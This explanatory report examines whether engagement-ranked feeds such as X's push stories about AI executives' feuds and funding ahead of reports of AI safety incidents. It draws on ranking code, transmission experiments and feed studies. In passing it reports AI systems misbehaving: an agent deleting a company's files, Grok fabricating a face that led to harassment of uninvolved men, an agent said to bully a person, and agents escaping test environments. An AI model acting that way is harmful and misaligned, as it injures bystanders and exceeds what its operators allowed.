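# Personalities, gossip and safety incidents: what social media attention does to public understanding of AI risk

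## What is being claimed, and how an engagement-ranked feed works

Much of the public discussion of artificial intelligence (AI) takes place on social media, and most large platforms choose what to show each user by predicting which posts that user will react to. Critics often say this distorts public understanding of AI risk. They argue that users see a great deal about who left which company, who has fallen out with whom and who is paying whom, and far less about AI systems that act outside their instructions. They also argue that the platforms widen this gap because quarrels draw reactions, and that voters and lawmakers misjudge the danger as a result.

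Lichtenberg (2026) comes close to the complaint in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, when explaining why some earlier warnings had little effect. When the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, fired chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023 and then took him back, much of the public read it as "an internal corporate story rather than a societal one". The Internet Governance Project (2026), a group that studies internet policy, made the opposite complaint. It argued that safety researchers have an incentive to look for danger, and that an AI caught bullying a human is "a lot more interesting in the attention economy". Both complaints could be right if quarrels and scares together crowd out duller material.

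The first complaint bundles three claims, and each can fail on its own:

1. Personality stories draw more attention than safety incidents of comparable importance.
2. Platform ranking adds to this imbalance, beyond what users would choose unaided.
3. The imbalance changes what the public and policymakers know or do.

Claim 1 could be true even if the platforms played no part, because people gossiped at work long before anyone ranked a feed. Ranking could also boost personality stories while incidents still get more attention, which would make claim 2 partly right and claim 1 wrong. Claim 3 could be false even if the other two are true. Someone who scrolls past ten posts about a boardroom fight and one about a runaway program may remember only the program, and a minister's staff may learn of incidents from briefings.

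The weakness in Claim 1 is the phrase "comparable importance". Importance has to be measured separately from coverage, such as by how many people an event hurt or what it revealed about human control of the system. Otherwise the measure assumes the answer. The claim also depends on whether attention is measured per post or in total. If users write a thousand posts about a feud and ten about an incident, the feud gets more total attention even if the average post about each gets the same amount.

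X, formerly Twitter, comes up in this debate more than its size would suggest. Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026) describes it as the place where hires, departures, research papers and technical arguments in AI circulate before other media cover them. But people who follow AI closely are a tiny part of X's users, and in January 2026 X had 125 million daily mobile users, against 141.5 million for Meta's Threads, so most people may never see a topic that dominates X for a week.

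### From candidate posts to a finished feed

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* describes three ways a post can reach people. In a subscription model, it goes to the author's followers. In a network model, those followers can also repost it to their own followers, so it can spread from person to person. In a purely algorithmic model, the platform shows it to whoever seems likely to react, and following hardly matters. Real platforms mix all three. Even where users choose whom to follow, the order of the feed matters a lot because few people reach the end of it. Instagram reported that in 2016 its users saw only 30% of the posts in their feeds.

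Scoring every post on the platform for every user would take far too long, so a ranked feed starts with a fast stage that gathers candidate posts. According to the description X (2026) published with its code in May, these are mainly recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from accounts the user doesn't follow that resemble what the user has reacted to before. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

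Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in various ways. On X, these include liking, replying, reposting, clicking and lingering on the post, as well as negative reactions such as muting the author or reporting the post. The model uses the user's own history, and on most platforms the estimates are based mainly on how similar users reacted to similar posts. X has removed what it calls "every single hand-engineered feature", so it does not manually specify which subjects matter. If a feed favours feuds, the model probably learned that pattern from users' behaviour.

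The platform then turns the estimates into one score:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(repost) + …

Each P is a predicted probability, and each w is a weight that the company sets, negative for reactions such as blocking. The weights multiply predictions for one particular user, not the likes and replies a post has already collected, as *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains. That blog post, written with AI help, goes through the fuller code that X released in mid-August 2026. Pensler covered the release at the time in *Auf GitHub*.

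The weights can change which post ranks first, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a user has a 2% chance of liking a post about two feuding executives and a 1% chance of replying to it. For a post about an AI program that deleted a company's files, the chances are 3% and 0.2%. If likes and replies both have a weight of 1, the feud post scores 0.030 and the incident post 0.032, so the incident comes first. If the weight on replies rises to 10, the feud post scores 0.12 and the incident post 0.05, so the feud comes first. The company raised the weight to get more conversation, not to promote feuds, but in this example feuds draw more replies. For a user who often replies to incident reports, the same weights could put the incident first.

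After some adjustments, for instance to stop one author from filling the screen, the platform sorts the posts by score. According to the blog post, X narrows a few thousand candidates to 50, and the user gets 35 of those after visibility checks remove some.

The model then uses the user's reactions to make its next predictions. People pay more attention to whatever is at the top, so it is hard to tell how much a reaction there reflects the post and how much its position. Authors also learn which posts get attention. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives the example of US politicians who became less civil because uncivil posts got more attention, and for that reason it treats "is it the users or the algorithm?" as a false choice.

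That is awkward for claim 2, which depends on some idea of what users would choose unaided. The usual stand-in is a feed in time order, like the one Twitter had before it introduced ranking in 2016. But that feed was full of reposts, so it still reflected other people's choices about what to pass on.

### Terms

The words in this debate are slippery, "engagement" and "incident" especially, so it helps to fix them.

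| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| View | One showing of a post on a screen, whether or not the user reads or believes it | A user scrolls past a post without stopping |
| Engagement | The recorded reactions to a post, such as likes, replies, reposts, saves and clicks | An angry reply, which counts as much as a friendly one |
| Engagement ranking | Ordering a feed by the reactions the platform expects each post to draw from the user | A user who often replies to posts about football sees football first |
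| Amplification | The extra showings a post gets from ranking, compared with a feed in time order | Ranking gives a post 900 views where time order would give it 300, so the amplification is 600 |
| AI agent | An AI system that takes a series of actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction | A coding assistant finds a bug, edits the files and runs the tests |
| Safety incident | An event in which an AI system caused harm or acted outside what its operators allowed | An agent with permission only to read a database deletes part of it |
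| Incident database | A public collection of recorded AI failures and harms, mostly built from press reports | A website lists chatbot failures by date, with links to the coverage |
| Personality story | An item whose main subject is a named person's conduct, motives, career or conflicts | A profile explains why two founders stopped speaking |
| Gossip | Talk about absent people's conduct or relationships, true or false, with no blame implied | Two engineers discuss why their old boss resigned |
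| Salience | How much weight people give an issue when a pollster asks what matters, as distinct from their opinion of it | A voter wants strict AI rules but names housing as the top issue |
| Focusing event | A sudden, visible event that moves an issue up the public or political agenda | An oil spill puts drilling rules before a legislature |

Amplification can be negative, meaning that an algorithm reduces a post's reach. A feed has limited room, and AI Snake Oil's *What is algorithmic amplification and why should we care?* points out that recommendation algorithms inevitably amplify some speech and suppress other speech.

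Safety incidents can involve chatbots as well as agents. In January 2026, after an immigration officer shot and killed a woman in Minneapolis, users on X reportedly asked the chatbot Grok to "unmask" the masked officer in the footage. According to the AI Incident Database, Grok generated a made-up face, which spread together with a false name, and at least two uninvolved men were allegedly harassed or had their reputations damaged. An incident can also occur without a victim. An agent that breaks out of a test environment and does nothing further has still acted outside what its operators allowed.

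### The companies and campaigners

OpenAI's main rival in this story is Anthropic, which is led by Dario Amodei and makes the Claude models. Google makes Gemini. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and also builds AI models. Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and acquired X, so one owner controls both a chatbot and the main platform where the AI industry talks. Nvidia designs the chips that most of these systems run on.

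Governments test models too. The UK's AI Security Institute hired technical staff from leading AI companies to evaluate models and, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, inspired similar institutes in other countries. ControlAI, a British nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, has worked with popular video creators, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The Midas Project, which criticises AI companies, is linked to the online publication Model Republic.

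The 2026 American election campaign brought in groups with much more money. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a committee that can spend unlimited amounts on elections. According to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026), it started with more than $100 million from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman to discourage AI regulation. It funds Build American AI, a "dark money" group, which does not disclose its donors. Innovation Council Action, led by Taylor Budowich, a longtime adviser to Donald Trump, is also a dark-money group. Public First Action campaigns on the safety side, and Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised secrecy on that side too. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reported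 that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to industry-affiliated groups before the midterms.

### Sorting the mixed cases

Personality stories and safety incidents are harder to tell apart in real items than in a table. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation on X and warned that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His announcement could be classed as career news or as a warning. A day later Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon had left two months before his shares in the company would have vested. That is a personal detail, but it bears on the warning because it suggests that he had no financial stake in being believed.

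In such cases, the category depends on what the individual post or article is mainly about, so one event can produce items in several categories. Coxon's thread is mainly about the risk from advanced AI, so it belongs in a separate category for arguments about risk. That means it is not a personality story, and it is not a safety incident because no AI system did anything in it. The report on his shares is mainly about his career and motives, so it counts as a personality story, however useful it is for judging the thread.

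Conversely, a safety incident with a named victim can look like a personality story. In February 2026 commentators argued over whether an AI agent had really "bullied" a person. A post about what the agent did and what its operator had allowed is about a safety incident, even if it names the target throughout, while a post about whether the target is likeable is a personality story.

Disputes over funding are the hardest of the three to classify. After Coxon's resignation, accounts on X accused people who warn about AI of running a paid influence campaign, and some extended the suspicion to the thread itself, a theory that the newsletter Obsolete rejected. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) made the reverse charge, that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks. It appeared in Model Republic, which is on one side of the dispute. In November, Model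 Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* reported that more than 80 influencers on X had likely been paid to promote mostly pro-industry articles. An item about what an organisation spends, and on which policies, is about politics and belongs in neither category. If it dwells on the greed or bad faith of a named donor, it is a personality story. Many items do both, and careful readers will sometimes classify them differently.

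### What each kind of evidence can show

Laboratory studies of what people choose to pass on are relevant to claim 1. They don't involve a platform, so they can reveal a preference for news about people but provide no evidence about ranking.

Counts of posts, views and articles are more direct evidence on claim 1, because they measure attention to real events. But a view count on a ranked platform reflects both what users like and what the platform showed them, so it cannot show whether claim 2 is true. Whoever does the counting also chooses the categories, and these seldom match the rule above.

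Incident databases are a poor basis for comparing what got attention with what deserved it, because most of them depend on attention themselves. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* draws automatically on news reports, so it leaves out incidents that no outlet covered. The Loss of Control Observatory collects reports that AI users post on X, and the news site AInauten cautions that a jump in such reports can mean only that more people are paying attention.

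For claim 2, published ranking code shows which reactions a platform rewards, but not which subjects benefit, because that depends on how people behave. Experiments that give some users a ranked feed and others a chronological one provide better evidence. Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) describes one with nearly 5,000 X users. It studied political opinion, so it applies to AI news only by analogy. Changing the feeds of a few thousand people also barely changes the habits of those whose posts they read.

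A single event, such as a famous resignation, can refute a sweeping version of any of the claims, but it is poor evidence of a general pattern because luck plays a large part in what spreads. A 2016 attempt to predict retweets, cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's essay, explained at most half of the variation. Information about a tweet's content hardly improved predictions based on who sent it.

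Claim 3 needs evidence from outside the platforms. Surveys can measure what people know, what they think and how salient AI is to them, but a change after a viral post may have other causes, such as a new data centre nearby. Experiments that show people different messages avoid this problem, but they usually measure only short-term effects. Officials leave a public record of speeches, hearings, bills and votes. A senator who quotes a post has seen it, but it is much harder to establish whether the post changed the senator's vote, particularly in a year when donors on both sides of the AI debate were also trying to change votes.

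## Why people pass on news about people: theories and transmission experiments

People gossiped long before ranked feeds existed, and one school of evolutionary psychology explains this by arguing that human intelligence evolved mainly to deal with other people, who can help, cheat or compete for rank. The psychologist Robin Dunbar went further, arguing that language arose partly so that people could keep track of each other in large groups. On this view, a story about who betrayed whom has an advantage over a story about a software fault even before a ranking model scores either.

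In rival theories, people pass on a story because it involves danger, bad news of any kind or, in one theory, disagreement. These theories make different predictions about the case that matters most to claim 1, in which an AI agent does something alarming and nobody in the story is named.

### Ten chains of four people

The usual experiment resembles the children's game of telephone. One person reads a short text and writes down what they remember, the next person reads that version, and so on down the chain. Researchers count how much of the original survives. *A bias for social information in human cultural transmission* (Mesoudi, Whiten and Dunbar, 2006) reports two such experiments, each with ten chains of four people. In the first, one text was gossip about Nancy, a student who was having an affair with her married professor and became pregnant. The other texts gave facts about Nancy's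 studies and career plans, and about the city of Denver. People passed on more of the gossip than of the other texts, and did so more accurately.

It was also the only text with a plot, so for the second experiment the researchers turned the others into chains of cause and effect. In one, Nancy's alarm clock breaks and she misses a lecture, and in another, dry summers in Colorado lead to forest fires. They also added a dull story about people, in which Nancy gets lost on the way to a swimming pool and asks an old man, who asks a bus driver for her. The stories about the affair and the swimming pool both survived better than those about the alarm clock and the fires, and did not differ significantly from each other. Mesoudi and his co-authors concluded that people favour news of social interactions, whether or not it is scandalous.

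If so, a report of two AI labs quietly cooperating should last as well as a report of a feud. In *The functions of language*, Redhead and Dunbar similarly found that people recalled social content of any kind better than ecological facts.

But the finding about gossip is less secure than the one about social information in general. Mesoudi later reanalysed the data with multilevel models, which allow for the fact that people in the same chain influence each other's results. According to the comments in the reanalysis script, *mesoudi2006_reanalysis.R*, people now came out as recalling gossip more accurately than the swimming-pool story, though not in greater total amount. An Edinburgh master's dissertation, *Fictional Stories Reveal Human Biases* (2011), repeated part of the experiment with another ten chains of four and lightly edited texts, and gossip did clearly better than the pool story.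 Scandal probably does help a little, but chance may have exaggerated the gap in the dissertation. The pool story was missing entirely from 11 of the 40 retellings, and once one person drops a story, nobody further down the chain can recover it.

The dissertation also questioned the main finding, since the alarm-clock story may have done badly because Nancy fails rather than because she is alone. In new versions, she succeeds by herself, either by borrowing a bike to reach the lecture or by finding the shop's mushrooms hidden under some lettuce. People remembered these stories neither significantly better than the ones in which she fails nor significantly worse than the gossip. Of those who remembered a success story, 84% remembered the trick. A story about an AI agent that gets round a restriction in an unexpected way is rather similar to the stories of Nancy's successes.

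### Remembering a story and choosing to share it

Facts about Denver are a weak comparison for a story about an affair. In *Serial killers, spiders and cybersex* (2015), Stubbersfield, Tehrani and Flynn compared social information with more frightening material, information relevant to survival. They had 106 people rate 17 urban legends, then picked two that scored high on social information (in one, a father and daughter accidentally have cybersex), two that scored high on survival information, and two that mixed both, such as a gang initiation story. The control was a passage about how Cheddar Gorge formed. Sixty people in 20 chains of three then read and retold the texts.

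The social and mixed legends survived equally well, the survival legends did worse, and the gorge text did worst. Danger alone therefore helped, but adding danger to stories about people made no difference. If the same applies to AI, this suggests that an agent incident with human characters should last as well as a feud, while one without them should do worse than a feud but better than a dry technical report.

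However, people can repost something without remembering it. In a further study, Stubbersfield and colleagues asked 30 students to rank six headlines by how much they wanted to read the story, and then to rank the full legends by how much they wanted to pass them on. Neither ranking differed significantly by type of legend, but 30 students are too few to rule out a moderate preference. But in an experiment that the paper cites, McGuigan and Cubillo (2013) told some ten- and eleven-year-olds one piece of social information and one piece of general knowledge, then left them to talk. The social information spread more often.

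*From Storytelling to Facebook* (Acerbi, 2022) compared retelling stories with sharing them. Each story had two versions that differed in one detail, such as a threatening version and a neutral one. In total, 1,080 people retold stories along chains of three, and another 1,200 read the same texts and said whether they would share them, either with friends or anonymously. Negative versions did better in both retelling and sharing, and the odds of someone agreeing to share them were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high as for neutral versions. Threatening versions did better in retelling, but their advantage in sharing was too small to distinguish from chance.

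That result is only weak evidence against the idea that frightening incidents spread through reposts because they are frightening, since Acerbi used a single story for each kind of content and asked about hypothetical sharing. The result for negative content is more robust, but it doesn't favour either side of claim 1, because a boardroom betrayal and a deleted database are both bad news.

Who tells the story might also matter. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues, in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives* (2021), played 163 people two invented creation myths, one in a high-prestige accent and one in a low-prestige accent. The high-prestige accent raised the odds of recalling a given detail by a factor of only 1.16, compared with 1.86 for details about survival. Social details had a larger effect than survival details, and details with negative emotion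 had a larger effect still. A story's content may therefore affect how well people remember it more than the speaker's fame does. But the experiment varied the prestige of the storyteller, so it didn't test whether people remember more when the subject is famous. It also didn't account for the large audience that a famous author starts with on a real platform.

### The wording of real posts

Studies of real posts can cover hundreds of thousands of decisions to share, but researchers have less control over what people see. In *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017) analysed 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change. They counted words that are both moral and emotional, such as "hate". Each additional word of this kind was associated with 19% more retweets on gun control, 17% on same-sex marriage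 and 24% on climate change, an average of about 20%. The effects multiply, so the model predicts about 73% more retweets for a tweet with three such words than for one with none (1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 1.73).

The study's results varied by topic, although people often cite it as proof that outrage spreads. Tweets about climate change tended to get more retweets if they used negative moral-emotional words. Tweets about same-sex marriage tended to get fewer if they used negative ones and many more if they used positive ones. Sad language was associated with less sharing on all three topics studied.

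Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, applied the same method to six other collections of tweets. Moral-emotional words predicted more sharing in only two of them. In one of the two, about Covid-19, the effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for the same factors as Brady's team, such as the author's number of followers. They then tried a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appeared in a tweet. It predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five of the six it did better than a simple count of moral-emotional words. They argued that very large datasets easily produce correlations like this, so a correlation alone is poor evidence that the wording caused the sharing.

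Later work suggests the effect is smaller but probably real. *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025) reports a replication on about 849,000 messages and a pooled analysis of 27 studies from five labs. In the pooled analysis, each moral-emotional word was associated with 13% more sharing on average (95% confidence interval 6% to 20%), according to *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications. Brady and Van Bavel tested causation more directly in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (2025). In five experiments with 2,498 people, adding moral-emotional language to political messages made people more willing to share them. This answers part of Burton's objection, although people who say they would share a post may not actually do so.

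Words about the opposing political side are much more strongly associated with sharing than negative words are. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, analysed about 2.7 million Facebook and Twitter posts by news outlets and members of the US Congress. Each word referring to the opposing party or its politicians was associated with a 67% increase in the odds of a share. On average, this association was about 4.8 times as strong as the one for negative words. Political crises can be an exception. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* (2025) found that expressions of solidarity within a party became better predictors of engagement after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and again after Joe Biden left the presidential race.

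All of this concerns American party politics, and quarrels about AI do not divide people so neatly. The share counts also partly reflect ranking.

*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson and colleagues, 2023) provides better evidence of causation. The website Upworthy used to show random visitors different headlines for the same story and keep the one that drew the most clicks. Across about 105,000 headline variations, each extra negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, so a headline that would have drawn 1,000 clicks would draw about 1,023. A bias of that size could not by itself cause gossip to crowd out news of a serious incident.

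*The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* (2025) found that moral-emotional language spread widely on Chinese social media when posts blamed individuals for an issue. The effect weakened or reversed for structural problems of governance. Where blame was mixed, frightening language spread and moral-emotional language could backfire. An agent incident could fall into any of these groups, depending on whether people blame a named engineer, the company's procedures or the way the whole industry builds such systems.

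### Dread, boredom and dispute

Researchers who study risk ask instead why the public worries about some hazards that experts rate as minor and shrugs at others that kill many people. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Roger Kasperson and colleagues (1988) proposed that news of a hazard passes through what they called stations, such as scientists, reporters, government agencies and groups of friends, each of which can strengthen or weaken the message. They called any such strengthening "amplification", whether or not a ranked feed is involved. It depends on how much information there is, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises. The public reaction can then do more damage than the event did. The reactor accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 caused no immediate deaths but did lasting harm to the American nuclear industry.

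Paul Slovic, one of the co-authors, had already found that people fear hazards that seem uncontrollable, potentially catastrophic and new. A small accident in a poorly understood system alarms them because they take it as a sign of worse to come. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage fits that description well, so no other theory here predicts a better chance of spreading for such an incident. The framework also allows for the opposite outcome, in which the stations play down a serious hazard. Online, the audience's reaction may become part of the message. PsyPost's *Virality on social media intensifies moral panics according to new study* describes a theory that people treat shares and likes as evidence of what they should worry about. If that is right, an incident may look safe simply because few people share it on its first day.

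In *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs (1972) described how public attention to a problem rises and fades in a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". A problem exists, and may be at its worst, before the public notices it. A dramatic event then causes alarm, along with confidence that society can fix the problem. People gradually realise how much a solution would require, and they become discouraged, frightened or bored. The issue then drops into the background, although the agencies and programmes set up in the meantime often survive. Downs thought this happened mainly to problems that hurt a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit many others, and are not exciting in themselves. AI agents that damage a few companies' files while saving time for millions of users would meet the first two conditions, but whether the problem is unexciting depends on what the agents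 do next.

The blogger and psychiatrist Scott Alexander argued in "The Toxoplasma of Rage" (2014) that the most controversial cases spread furthest. In one of his examples, the animal rights group PETA offered to pay the water bills of poor families in Detroit if they gave up meat. The offer annoyed many people and got far more attention than the patient work of groups that hardly anyone objects to. Alexander suggested that people show more loyalty to a cause by defending a doubtful case than by condemning something everyone condemns. He also suggested that a doubtful case gives opponents something to attack, so each side's response keeps the other talking about it.

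He supported the argument with well-chosen examples but didn't count the clear-cut cases that also spread widely. Rathje found that people share posts about opponents, which fits the argument, but didn't test whether doubtful cases spread more than clear ones. The argument implies that attention to an AI incident will fade quickly if the company admits it and everyone deplores it. Attention should last longer for an incident like the one in February 2026, when commentators disagreed about whether an agent had "bullied" anyone.

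### Where the predictions conflict

| Theory | A feud between two AI executives | An alarming agent incident with no named person |
|---|---|---|
| Social information | Spreads well | Struggles unless writers add human characters |
| Negativity | Spreads if someone behaves badly or gets hurt | Spreads well |
| Dread and social amplification | Spreads little, unless it casts doubt on who controls the technology | Spreads well, especially if it looks like the first of its kind |
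| Issue-attention cycle | May keep people interested after they tire of the problem itself | Spreads at first, then less with each repetition |
| Controversy | Spreads if both executives have a case | Spreads if people disagree about what happened or whose fault it was |

An actual feud seldom helps to choose between these theories, because it usually involves people, bad behaviour and disagreement all at once. Researchers could separate them by testing four versions of a report on one incident. In the report, an agent deletes either a hospital's patient records or a folder of old test files, and the report either names the employee supervising it or mentions no person. Both theories predict that the version with the patient records and the named employee will be shared most, so the useful comparison is between the deleted patient records with no person and the deleted test files with a named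 employee. If people share the first more, dread matters more than human interest, and if they share the second more, the reverse is true. Participants would have to choose whether to share the report, since Acerbi's results show that a memory test could give a different answer.

Readers may treat the AI agent as a character. The same event can be reported as "the program wrote to a folder outside its permissions" or as "the AI tried to escape". If the second wording spreads about as well as a version with a named human, then the theory of social information applies to anything that seems to have intentions, not only to humans. It would then conflict much less with the theory of dread, because the most frightening agent incidents tend to be those in which the system appears to scheme.

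Real incidents allow a rougher comparison between cases with a named victim and cases without one. But victims can give interviews and post screenshots, which gives others more material to share. A fair comparison would have to match incidents on severity and on how much evidence became public.

Researchers could test the controversy argument by keeping the damage the same and varying whether independent experts accept the company's explanation. Alexander's account predicts that people will share the story more when the experts reject the explanation, and that much of the extra sharing will come from people who already had a side in the debate. Kasperson's framework also predicts that dispute will increase attention, but by making people worry, so the increase should include people with no side.

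Testing Downs's theory requires a series of incidents over months. If a fifth agent escape gets much less attention than the first, despite similar severity, the public is behaving as Downs described. A decline is also consistent with the social amplification framework, but only if people have come to see such escapes as familiar and under control, which a survey could check. If attention falls while fear of losing control of AI stays high, boredom is the better explanation.

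## What platforms promote: ranking code and feed experiments

Claim 2, that ranking adds to the imbalance, is true only if a ranked feed shows users a higher ratio of quarrels to reports of AI systems misbehaving than the same users would see in a chronological feed. Published code shows how this could happen, and experiments have found something similar in party politics, but none of the studies below measured it for news about AI.

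### The weights Twitter published in 2023

On 31 March 2023 Twitter put much of its recommendation code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major platform had published its engagement formula before. The formula was a weighted sum of predicted reactions, like the one described earlier. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* and the software vendor PostEverywhere give these weights from the repository:

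| Predicted reaction | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 |
| Reply that the post's author then reacts to | 75 |
| Negative feedback | −74 |
| Report | −369 |

A predicted reply therefore counted 27 times as much as a predicted like. Messing (2023), in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, valued a reply at 27 reposts, twice the figure in the table. Messing wrote within days of the release, and Twitter revised the weights file soon afterwards, which probably explains the difference. If so, the company halved the value of a reply in about a week without changing the ranking code.

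The list has no weight for saves. That could matter for AI news, because people tend to save long technical accounts of incidents for later without replying to them.

Twitter also withheld the trained models and the data behind them, citing users' privacy, so outsiders could not test which of two posts would rank higher. They could see that Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. According to the Knight Institute's essay, this does not necessarily mean two to four times the reach, because reach also depends on how users react to the post.

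*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examined a later version of the code, from September 2025. It found 13 places where the working code relied on something X had not released. The public code set all 30 ranking weights to zero, and X kept the real values elsewhere. The subscriber multipliers no longer ran, although the ranking model still received each author's subscription status. The code could also sort posts into 32 topics, including technology, but used the topics only for metrics and logging. The audit found no rule in that release that favoured or buried a subject such as AI.

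### An incident report against a quarrel

Suppose a user's feed has room for one more post, either a careful account of an AI agent that deleted a customer's data or a researcher's accusation that a rival lied. The reaction rates below are invented, and the ranking weights are from 2023.

| Reaction | Incident report | Quarrel |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 8%: 0.5 × 0.08 = 0.0400 | 2%: 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.0100 |
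| Repost | 3%: 1 × 0.03 = 0.0300 | 0.5%: 1 × 0.005 = 0.0050 |
| Reply | 0.2%: 13.5 × 0.002 = 0.0270 | 1%: 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.1350 |
| Reply the author reacts to | 0.01%: 75 × 0.0001 = 0.0075 | 0.02%: 75 × 0.0002 = 0.0150 |
| Save | 4%: no weight, so 0 | 0.1%: no weight, so 0 |
| **Score** | **0.1045** | **0.1650** |

The quarrel ranks above the incident report, even though the user is four times as likely to like the report, six times as likely to repost it and forty times as likely to save it.

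If the reply weight is r and everything else stays the same, the incident report scores 0.0775 + 0.002r and the quarrel scores 0.0300 + 0.01r. The quarrel ranks higher only when r is above about 5.9. At r = 5, for example, the incident report scores 0.0875 and the quarrel 0.0800.

If Twitter had given saves the same weight as replies, the incident report would also have scored far above the quarrel, because saves would have added 13.5 × 0.04 = 0.54 to the report's score and only 13.5 × 0.001 = 0.0135 to the quarrel's.

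Different rates could reverse the result, since an incident report that starts an argument about blame could easily draw more replies than a stale feud.

### What X published in 2026

In January 2026 Musk promised to publish X's new algorithm within a week and again every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. The first release came on 20 January. By May, X had added a small trained model that outsiders could run, but its description still gave the scoring formula without the numbers. The description listed fifteen predicted reactions, which did not include saves.

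X's August release included the weights and details of the filters, according to Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, which carried a report by TechCrunch. X also began letting people who had posted at least ten times in the past month download a file showing any labels it had put on their account or posts.

Social Media Today listed the main ranking weights. Copying a post's link counts for 20. Replying, quoting and sharing by private message count for about 5 each, a repost for 1 and a like for 0.5. Predicted reports count for −234 and mutes for −59. A reply now counts ten times as much as a like, down from 27 times.

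In the example, the new weights for likes, reposts and replies alone would rank the incident report first, by 0.080 to 0.065. But copied links are weighted so heavily that a small difference in the chance of copying can reverse the order. Suppose the user has a 0.02% chance of copying the link to the incident report and a 0.1% chance of copying the link to the quarrel. That adds 0.004 to the incident report's score and 0.020 to the quarrel's, so the quarrel ranks first, by 0.085 to 0.084.

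The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes another rule that may matter more for AI. When two people follow each other, X raises the reply weight on their original posts from 5 to 20. In the example, again counting only likes, reposts and replies, the quarrel would then outscore the other post by 0.215 to 0.110. AI researchers on X often follow one another, so the rule could fill their feeds with colleagues' arguments, but it would not do this for a user who follows none of them. People who work in AI may therefore overestimate how much of the quarrelling the public sees.

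Other rules can lower the ranking of posts in a long-running quarrel. X multiplies the scores of replies and reposts by 0.75, even when the user follows the account, and reduces the score of each further post by the same author. The weights alone don't show how much each reaction contributes to a typical score, because X gives rare reactions larger weights partly to offset their rarity.

Keith Coleman, an X vice-president, told TechCrunch that people could run some of the systems, including the ranker, outside the company. They still could not reconstruct what the public saw in a particular week, because that depends on millions of private histories. Outsiders also cannot confirm that the code a platform publishes is the code it runs. Bekavac and Mayer describe this limit, though they did not analyse the 2026 code.

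### Ranked feeds and feeds in time order

Researchers can study what a ranking algorithm promotes by comparing its feed with a chronological one. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025) reports such a comparison for 806 Twitter users. The researchers collected the top tweets in each user's ranked feed and those the user would have seen in chronological order, then asked the user about them. Of the political tweets in the ranked feed, 62% expressed anger and 46% expressed hostility towards the other political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm selected, and said that the hostile tweets made them feel worse about their opponents.

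This is probably the closest anyone has come to testing claim 2, and it supports a modest version of the claim. Ranking raised the share of political tweets that were hostile by eight percentage points. But more than a third of political tweets in the chronological feed were already hostile, so most of the hostility came from what people chose to write, repost and follow.

A 2026 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* examined the kinds of engagement that X's feed learns from. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reported that people who call themselves Democrats got more ragebait, for reasons that remain unclear. According to Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the algorithm counts outrage as interest. If this also happens with posts about AI, someone who keeps replying to AI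 warnings to mock them will be shown more warnings.

### Whether the feed changes opinions

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues tested how X's feed ranking affects its users' politics. As Nature Asia reported, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to a ranked or a time-ordered feed for about seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the time-ordered feed to the ranked one used X more and moved to the right on some questions. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans stress, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. The researchers found no significant change in party identification.

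Switching the ranking off had little effect, probably because people kept following the conservative activists they had started following while it was on. The ranked feed also showed more posts by activists and fewer by traditional news outlets.

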